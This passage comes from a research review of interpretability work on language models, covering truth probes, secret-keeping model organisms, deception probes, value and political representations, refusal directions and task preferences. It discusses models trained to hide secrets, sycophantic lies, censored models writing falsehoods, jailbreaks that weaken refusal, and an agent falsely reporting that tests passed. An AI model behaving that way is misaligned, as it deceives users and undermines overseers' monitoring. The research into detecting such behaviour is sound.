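How well a truth probe generalizes depends on the layer as well as the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on positive statements about cities was nearly perfect on other positive statements. On negated ones, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, because it had picked up a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not". A direction that tracks truth regardless of negation became equally prominent at about layer 12 and dominated in the middle of the network. Bao and colleagues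 had measured the base version of this model at layer 12, so some of the failures they found may have come from the choice of layer.

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. A probe trained on the claim that exactly two of two listed cities are in France scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the model represented whether those statements were true, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two or three. Even for simple facts, asking in the prompt whether a statement was correct produced a direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the decline.

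The format of the text can also affect how well a probe works. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements transfer well to short conversations that end in a lie. They transfer less well to other formats, such as conversations with an earlier lie, but do better if every prompt ends with the same phrase about truth and lies.

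*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for both the successes and the failures. A model may have some directions that track truth in many domains and others that track it in only one, and a probe trained on one domain may find a mixture of both. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. After removing the general directions from the activations, the researchers could still find directions that tracked truth in a single domain but performed near chance in the others.

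The angle between two probes also predicted transfer almost perfectly when it was computed with more weight on the directions in which the test activations vary. The ordinary cosine predicted transfer much less well, because two probes can look dissimilar when they differ in thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary.

### Facts a model ranks correctly but doesn't produce

A truth probe is easier to assess when researchers already know the answer that the model fails to give. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

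The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Six candidate answers, two of them correct, give eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
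| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", although the probe ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones. The probe still gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so "knowledge" here means only a correct ranking.

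Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score exceeded the best external one by an average of 40%, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Part of the gap may come from the probe's training on labelled answers to other questions, which gave it an advantage over asking the model to check an answer.

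A gap between a probe's result and a model's output is not enough to show that the model is lying. These gaps don't involve deception, since the models had no reason to conceal who makes a bus. The failure occurs somewhere between recognising an answer and producing it.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To study deliberate concealment, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One gives hints about a secret word but never writes it, like the models that Karvonen and colleagues used to test their oracles. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what it decoded. The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess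 the secret.

When the models were answering ordinary requests, the auditor usually guessed their secrets better with tokens from the logit lens or with sparse autoencoder features than with the conversation alone. The same readouts from the original models, before they learned the secrets, gave almost no benefit, so the useful information came from the training that taught the secrets. Tokens worked better than descriptions of features, which were often too broad to identify a specific secret.

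The internal methods worked less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so the activations often did not contain it. It is therefore better to examine the activations while the model is using the secret.

Methods that worked only through the text of the conversation did best overall. With some of them, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The secret word was harder to identify because training had strongly suppressed it.

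An earlier version of the study had the problem Nanda warns about. In two of the three kinds of model, the activations were biased towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, which made the internal methods look better than they were. Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

Some released models already suppress facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) studied Chinese models such as Qwen3 that often write falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers detected the falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model could, so a different question was enough to elicit much of the knowledge these models suppressed. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative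 that required less computation.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to detect replies that a model represents as false or misleading. Ying and colleagues tested whether truth probes could do this. Their probes transferred to most existing tests in which a model has an incentive to lie, for example to hide an insider trade, but failed on two new datasets, where the AUROC was about 0.55.

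One of these datasets concerned sycophancy. The researchers first asked the model a science question with no context, to get its usual answer. They then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to agree. In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as the lie. The probe should have scored close to 0 on this dataset if it detected only literal truth, and close to 1 if it detected compliance with the instruction, but its actual score was close to neither.

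Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that worked on all of them. The model therefore contains the information needed to detect sycophantic lies, and the narrower probes failed because of what they had learned. But developers would have to anticipate each kind of lie to include it in the probe's training data. Post-training seems to make the narrower probes' failure worse. Probes trained on four of the ordinary truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.

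A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because AUROC averages performance over every threshold and a monitor has to use one. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow normal curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies then catches only half of the deceptive ones. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 replies will produce 50 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At an AUROC of 0.55, a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies would catch fewer than 2% of the deceptive ones. We therefore can't tell from Ying and colleagues' AUROC scores how often their probes would flag an honest model as deceptive, which depends on the threshold and the conversations being monitored.

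Ying and colleagues also steered with their truth directions. In Llama-8B, most single-domain directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a by-product of several narrower ones that affect the model's answers. However, the test used only factual questions, and the general direction also contained information about sycophancy, which may have interfered with the result.

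### A shared axis for "good" and "true"

A truth probe could pass many of these tests while measuring something closer to approval. Lu, Song and Wang reported in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (October 2025) that eight open models judge what is good and what is true largely along one direction. They named it the valence-assent axis, where valence is how good or bad something is and assent is agreement that a claim is true.

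Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers asked it to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations just before it answered. They applied principal component analysis to activations from a set with roughly equal numbers of supported and opposed statements. At layer 28, the leading component accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and an activation's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

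They then added multiples of this direction to the activations during other tasks. The model's ratings of news headlines became more positive or more negative, depending on the sign of the multiple. When the model chose between two words, steering changed its preference between "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on "apple" and "banana", so steering doesn't simply push the model towards one option or make its choices random.

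To compare the direction from the value statements with truth, Lu and colleagues had the model judge simple claims about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b", and found the leading direction in those activations. Scores along the two directions correlated at 0.995. When simple sums replaced the alphabet claims, the correlation was 0.988.

Steering also changed the model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues asked it to explain its thinking before answering factual questions, and steered it towards the wrong answer. If the axis affected only the final word, the reasoning would stay correct and contradict the answer. Such contradictions did become more common, but the model also often invented false premises that supported the answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". When asked about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when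 steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". Stronger steering towards a wrong answer produced more of these coherent but false arguments in all eight models, including the largest, which has 72 billion parameters.

The same happened when the researchers asked for a critical evaluation of claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth". Steering moved the model from scepticism to endorsement, and the model selected evidence to match. At the strongest settings, the judge model rated as sound only 66.7% of the arguments against the claims and 36.7% of the arguments for them. Comparing these results with steering along other directions of equal length would help show how much of this decline is specific to the axis.

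The correlation of 0.995 overstates how similar the two directions are. As vectors, they correlate at only 0.64, and across the eight models the figure ranges from 0.38 to 0.80. Suppose the activations in some task vary only in their first number. Projecting them onto (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8) would then rank them identically, even though the cosine between those directions is only 0.6. If the second number varied too, the two projections would give different results. "Good" and "true" may therefore share an axis in short, forced judgements but not elsewhere.

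The researchers read the activations just before the model wrote "right" or "wrong", so the axis may largely represent the coming answer, which would also explain part of the overlap. In seven of the eight models, scores on the axis predicted the model's own answers to the alphabet questions better than they predicted the truth. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time, and the axis predicted its answers perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but the truth much less well (0.706). The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, which answered 78% of the questions correctly, although the axis separated true from false claims almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). In that model, the axis seems to contain knowledge that the answers didn't fully express.

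Ying and colleagues' results make it harder to attribute the whole overlap to the answer the model is about to give. They trained probes on ethical statements about conduct, such as telling a jury the correct information, labeled good or bad. These probes could also sort factual claims into true and false, even though they read the average activation over a statement and the model was not about to answer "right" or "wrong".

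The true statements in a probe's training set may also be the ones the model approves of or is about to endorse. A probe meant to read the model's beliefs could then give a high score to a comforting falsehood. One way to check is to test the probe on unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods, such as "Smallpox killed millions of people" and "Smallpox never killed anyone". A probe that tracks truth should score the first statement higher, while one that tracks valence should score the second higher.

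### Truth, someone else's belief and the next words

What a model represents as true can differ from what it represents a user as believing, and from what it is about to say. In ordinary conversations all three usually agree, so high accuracy there doesn't reveal which one a probe reads. Suppose a model reliably says that whales are mammals when the question is neutral. Three other conversations would separate the possibilities:

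| Conversation | Model's neutral answer | User's belief | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user thinks whales are fish, and the model agrees to please them | Mammals | Fish | Fish |
| The user thinks whales are fish, and the model corrects them | Mammals | Fish | Mammals |
| The user thinks whales are mammals, and the prompt tells the model to lie | Mammals | Mammals | Fish |

A probe that tracks what the model represents as true should give "Whales are mammals" a high score in all three conversations. A probe that tracks the user's belief should give it a high score only in the third, and one that tracks the model's upcoming reply should do so only in the second.

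Published probes have made both kinds of mistake. The probes that tracked Alice's dislike of capitalism were apparently detecting a character's opinion. Ying and colleagues cite work by Long and colleagues in which probes tracked the answer a prompt told the model to give rather than the truth.

The neutral answer is only a proxy for what the model treats as true. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that a model can give a wrong neutral answer while ranking the right one first internally, so it makes sense to begin with questions that the model answers correctly under many wordings. What the model treats as true might also change during the conversation. If a user claims a doctorate in marine biology, the model has some reason to reconsider, and a lower score might then reflect persuasion instead of flattery.

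Researchers could compare runs in which the coding agent writes the same report but the log shows a failed test in some and a pass in others. Because the report is the same, any difference in the activations must come from the log. That difference might reflect only the word "failed", so the comparison should also include logs where the word refers to an earlier test that has since passed. If the probe still distinguishes a current failure from a resolved one while the agent is writing "all tests passed", the agent is much less likely to have misread the log.

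## Explaining moral judgements, stated values and refusals

When a chatbot says it is wrong to secretly read a partner's messages, an internal representation of betrayal may have led to that judgement. Or the chatbot may only be repeating a pattern of words that is common in its training data, which critics call moral mimicry. The first explanation, unlike the second, predicts that the representation will be active when the chatbot reads a story of betrayal that never uses the word, and that changing the representation will change the judgement.

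A model could pass both tests and still not value loyalty. To predict the next word in both a general's memoirs and a pacifist's diary, it has to represent conflicting values, and it can't act on all of them. A model represents a value if its activations track that value in what it reads or writes. It holds the value only if that representation also shapes what it does by default, including when nobody mentions the value and when acting on it means giving up something else. Holding a value in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness.

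### Moral foundations in fourteen models

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces them all to perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and in the instruction-tuned version of each.

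The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and about as many describing breaches of convention that are odd but not immoral. Each foundation's direction is the difference between the mean activations for its scenarios and for contrasting ones. Using breaches of convention as the contrast keeps the direction from just marking that someone broke a rule. The scenarios had similar average lengths across categories, and the moral ones weren't consistently more negative in tone.

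The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the moral posts scored higher than the baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. These gaps are modest. If the scores are normally distributed, a random moral post outscores a random baseline post about 69% of the time at the largest gap and about 55% at the smallest. The researchers also reported each gap at the layer where it was largest, which inflates the figures. Still, the directions carried over from tidy invented scenarios to ordinary people's writing, which they probably would not have done if they had captured only the scenarios' phrasing.

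Because the base models already had these directions, the moral distinctions must come from pretraining. Post-training changed these distinctions differently in each model family. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed all five gaps in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama models more consistent. Moral texts scored below the baseline in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4% after post-training.

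In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the care direction included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten closest features changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire more than steering with the whole direction did.

Across all 14 models, steering with the whole direction changed the questionnaire scores almost linearly in 68 of 70 cases. However, each fit used only seven steering strengths, at a layer chosen because it responded well. The questionnaire items are also directly about the foundations, so a direction that made the model talk approvingly about authority would raise the authority score whether or not it affected anything else. Steering also shifted answers about political views and a different set of values in the ways that human surveys would predict, but those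 answers are self-descriptions too. The results are good evidence that a model's stated values depend on internal moral distinctions, but they don't show that its conduct also depends on them.

Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as support for the theory that morality has several irreducible parts. That conclusion seems too strong, since averaging texts about five different subjects will usually give five different directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites related work in which the foundations' directions overlapped somewhat, with average cosines of about 0.25, and didn't fall into the two clusters that the theory predicts.

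### From an abstract value to a concrete decision

A model that can define curiosity might not recognise it in a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and rest. For each value, they collected 800 short explanations of general statements, half of them about the value. GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evoked the value, and they trained a linear probe to predict the ratings from the model's activations.

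The researchers then applied the probes, without further training, to descriptions of concrete events and to reasoning about decisions. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on that value's probe than on the probes for other values. A probe that detected only abstract moralising would not have distinguished the values this way. Ratings by three newer language models agreed closely with the probes' scores on the events. However, language models wrote many of the texts and did all the rating, so the agreement could partly reflect associations these models share.

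Steering the models by adding a value's direction made them more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the option that expressed it. Subtracting the direction did the opposite. But steering didn't change whether the models judged abstract descriptions to be about the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as anchors that are hard to move.

A simpler explanation is that the abstract cases were too easy. The models were almost certain about nearly all of them, whereas the researchers had removed the events and decisions that the models were very certain about. Since a probability near 0% or 100% barely moves when the log odds change, the same change to the representation would appear to have a strong effect on the events and decisions but none on the abstract cases. Comparing the changes in log odds, or using ambiguous abstract descriptions,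 would show whether the difference is real.

The effect on decisions is the study's most relevant finding on whether models hold values, but successful steering doesn't show that the models' unsteered choices depend much on that representation.

### Values shown by default and values assigned by a prompt

Developers can get a model to express a value through training or by writing "You value tradition" in its prompt. Han, Lim and colleagues found in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (ICML 2026) that the internal processes behind these two methods only partly overlap, so a value assigned in a prompt may not be a good stand-in for one the model shows by default.

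The researchers took 26,334 real user queries relevant to ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence. Models answered each query once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that assigned a value. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a default vector for the empty prompt and a prompted vector for the value prompt. The researchers then ablated each vector's direction from the other to isolate what was specific to each.

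The effects of steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these vectors, averaged over the ten values and five languages, were:

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The overlap therefore accounts for much of the effect. It also seems to encode the values' meaning, because the vectors came from English text but worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Schwartz's psychological theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The directions common to both conditions roughly reproduced this circle, but the remaining differences did not.

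The part specific to the prompted vector concerned obedience more than any particular value. The difference between the prompted and default vectors was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along the average difference made models follow unrelated instructions more closely, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation, and made them more likely to obey prompts that conflicted with their safety training. This may explain why, after the overlap was removed, the prompted vector kept most of its effect on the questionnaire but only half of its effect on free-form answers, since a more obedient model can easily select "very much like me".

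Default steering produced more varied language than prompted steering. For achievement, its most frequent words included "work" and "project", while prompted steering more often produced "achievement" and "goals". A researcher who studies an assigned value may therefore mistake a representation of following instructions for a representation of the value. The default vector could also partly represent topic, because answers that express achievement may mostly come from questions about careers. But it probably represents more than topic, since it also affects answers to dilemmas between two values.

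### Political leaning before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show whether training removed a leaning or only stopped the model from expressing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress had yielded a direction in the post-trained model that separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam measured both versions along that direction on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, science or history.

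The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the post-trained model's from −0.011 to 0.388. Given the start of a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model continued in the foundation's own voice, while the post-trained model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Five dictionary features for partisan policy content were occasionally active in the base model but inactive on all 84 prompts after post-training.

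The post-trained scores clustered around 0.169, on the Republican side of zero, but Tam shows that this doesn't indicate a hidden conservative leaning. About 68% of the figure is a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the rest came from one feature that responds to formal, numbered lists, a style that happened to be more common in the Republican tweets.

Tam then steered both versions with individual features on 12 prompts. Steering with a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric made the base model describe federal diversity programmes as a joke, while the post-trained model still gave a neutral description. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan representations intact but disconnects them from the output.

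"Severs" overstates the result. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the same post-trained model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some issues, so a connection remains. The single policy features moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the whole direction, and may have been too weak. A safer conclusion is that post-training made the model's text much less sensitive to these features. Tam also notes that scores from the base model may not be strictly partisan, because the probe came from the post-trained model, and that the pattern may not hold for other models.

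Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026) that "left" and "right" are too coarse as categories to look for in a model's representations. They split political opinion into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions and trained probes on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 10,000 statements. At their best layers, the probes identified a statement's leaning with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. The split mattered most in early layers. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. A probe for a single left–right axis did worse on statements from outside the training data.

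Hu and colleagues also describe a case in which a model's answer didn't match its intermediate layers. They asked Mistral-7B whether taxing the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or negative social impact, and read those layers with the logit lens. Without steering, the model favoured "positive". When they steered it to the right, the layers moved towards "negative", but in the last two layers the top word became "subject", as in "This is a subjective question".

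This resembles the neutral surface that Tam describes, and it shows that late layers can override an opinion formed earlier. But the researchers had introduced that opinion by steering, so this single example doesn't establish that the model conceals opinions of its own. The probes' high accuracy doesn't establish it either, because they detect the leaning of the statement a model is reading, which the model could represent without agreeing with the statement.

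### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusals allow a clearer test, because a model either answers or doesn't. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) recounts that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many chat models is associated with a single direction. Removing this direction suppresses refusals, and adding it causes them. Many researchers assumed that it represented harmfulness.

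*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so those for a harmful request that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

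Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that alone can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Here the word that acknowledges harm sounds like agreement, and the word that denies it sounds like a refusal:

| Request described | Steering | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
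| Making a cake | None | No |
| Making a cake | Add harmfulness | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Add refusal | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Subtract harmfulness | No |
| Making a bomb | Add refusal | No |

The last row gives the strongest evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding it should have made the model more certain that a bomb is dangerous, but the model answered "No" when asked whether it was. A reader of the researchers' online account, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction might work at a shallow level by producing words of refusal, and left open whether models represent the act of declining itself.

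Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The conference abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changes the harmfulness representation. In a Qwen2 model, a detector based on that representation caught 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

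Some results do not fit this pattern. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. An apparent effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disappeared in a stricter test whose controls were random directions of the same size. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the attainable maximum.

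The measured similarity between a model's harm and refusal directions may depend heavily on the prompts. If a model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, sorting the requests by harm or by refusal gives the same two groups, so the two directions will be identical at any one token. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between them at the end of the request in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and attributes it to this overlap. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm and refusal as the same thing, unless the data include enough cases where they differ.

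Refusals probably differ in how a model represents them. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks, while mistaken refusals of safe requests vary with the task and span more dimensions. Removing the shared direction is therefore a poor way to correct mistaken refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals made for safety with those made because the model lacks the answer, and describes a shared commitment to refuse that later becomes specific to the reason.

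### How much moral content a refusal uses

A model might refuse a request because it is broadly wrong, or only because the model detects danger. Reblitz-Richardson tried to distinguish these in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also released checkpoints from its training. Reblitz-Richardson first found the directions that separate moral from neutral texts in three datasets. These directions had nearly settled by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999, and fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model, with a cosine of 0.155 compared with a strict chance level of 0.07. This fits the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggested that post-training connects harms the model learned about in pretraining to a common refusal.

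A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints, including early ones. This suggests that the task was easy, perhaps solvable from vocabulary alone, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model understood morality at each stage.

The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite judgements. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request into the other, but only along the leading directions of the moral content, and measured how much of the full patch's effect this reproduced. The experiment measured effects as shifts along the directions for judging and refusing, rather than by counting changed answers.

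| Moral directions patched | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgement used more of the content as more became available, while refusal's use of it levelled off. Patching along the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that OLMo refuses because it represents harm, and that its other moral representations add little.

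The gap is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for a related measure of the difference ran from −7 to 39 percentage points. OLMo also refuses few requests of this kind, about 17% even at the highest severity, which makes refusal awkward to study in this model. The result doesn't hold for every model family either. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on much broader moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two, but there were too few pairs to draw a firm conclusion.

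### Representing a value and holding it

The Llama result is one of the better reasons to think that some models hold values to some degree. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Its refusals and moral judgements therefore seem to share part of a process, and it refuses by default, without anyone telling it which values to apply. Even if the model is only predicting what a decent assistant would write, that seems enough for holding a value in a functional sense, provided the prediction reliably depends on a representation of what is right and determines what the model does.

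Sceptics can point out that the same representations serve values the model doesn't act on. A base model can continue a sentence in the voice of either the Heritage Foundation or the American Civil Liberties Union, and one line in a system prompt can assign a chatbot a new value. Gemma's preferences between tasks changed almost completely when it played an evil character. Few people would say a person held a value if a single sentence could replace it. One reply is that the value belongs to the assistant character, which post-training makes the default, rather than to the network as a whole. The value would then be real but only as stable as the character. Stated preferences can also fail to affect a model's work, as when models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly.

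The two views predict different results when a value is relevant but nobody mentions it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to build a newsletter sign-up form, and the agent by default collects only an email address. If removing the agent's privacy direction made it also ask for a birthday and a phone number, without making its code worse, that would be evidence that it held privacy as a value. If the removal changed only its answers to questions about privacy, the direction would explain what the agent says about privacy and little else. Zhang and colleagues' decision test comes closest to this experiment, since weakening a value's representation changed the models' choices. But each choice included an option that plainly expressed the value, which made the value much harder to overlook than in the sign-up form task.

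## Explaining what a model chooses

A model that picks debugging a program over writing a poem may represent debugging as the better task, or it may pick it for a reason unrelated to preference, such as the order of the options. Gilg and colleagues looked for what they call an evaluative representation, which stands for how favourable something is to the model in its current context, such as ice cream being good. A descriptive representation stands for a property of the thing itself, such as ice cream being cold.

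### A direction that predicts the preferred task

In their study of May 2026, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation x at the end of the task prompt:

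û = w · x + b

They call the weights w the preference vector. On new tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic's tasks were still 0.834 and 0.872.

A probe could predict the utilities well by detecting a task's topic, since models tend to choose tasks on some topics and avoid others. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on vectors from a text encoder, a model that summarises a text's content as numbers. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the original one.

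A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When a prompt said "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", both models changed their choices about cheese-related tasks, and the probe's scores changed closely in line with those choices (r ≈ 0.95). These prompts almost state the answer, so the probe might only have detected a match between prompt and task. But the scores also tracked the choices when the stated preferences conflicted, as with a maths problem about cheese for a model told to love cheese and find maths tedious (r = 0.88). Another test changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from a fascination with talks about AI to a dislike of them. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

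The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions and filled in an answer to each. Under Gemma's default assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones, but under an evil persona they scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe rated the harmful versions lower in both cases. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the request, and in Qwen, the gap only shrank. The encoder isn't a purely descriptive baseline either, because its ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie.

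### From the options to the answer

Gilg and colleagues then added the preference vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of an activation's typical length, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers set the 6% limit after seeing the results, but that decision can't explain so large an effect.

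They also found where Gemma seems to store its choice. Steering on the task words worked best between layers 17 and 26. To study a later stage of processing, they ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation from the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying it at a single layer from 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices, while copying it at layer 35 or later reversed almost none. Gemma therefore appears to evaluate each task as it processes the words, store a choice at the end of the prompt, and use it before layer 35.

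The activation stores a position, among other things. Copying it from a prompt about two unrelated tasks still reversed about 31% of choices, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same.

The preference vector is thus sufficient to change Gemma's choices, but it doesn't seem necessary for them. Removing it from every token left 98–99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. The researchers suggest that other directions also carry the preference. They acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but removing random directions changed 4–25% of choices, which counts against that explanation. That result is also puzzling, because a random direction should contain little that the model uses.

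Qwen is another exception. Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate changed its choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's mixture-of-experts design may make it harder to steer.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A month earlier, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had approached a model's choices by starting from emotions, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

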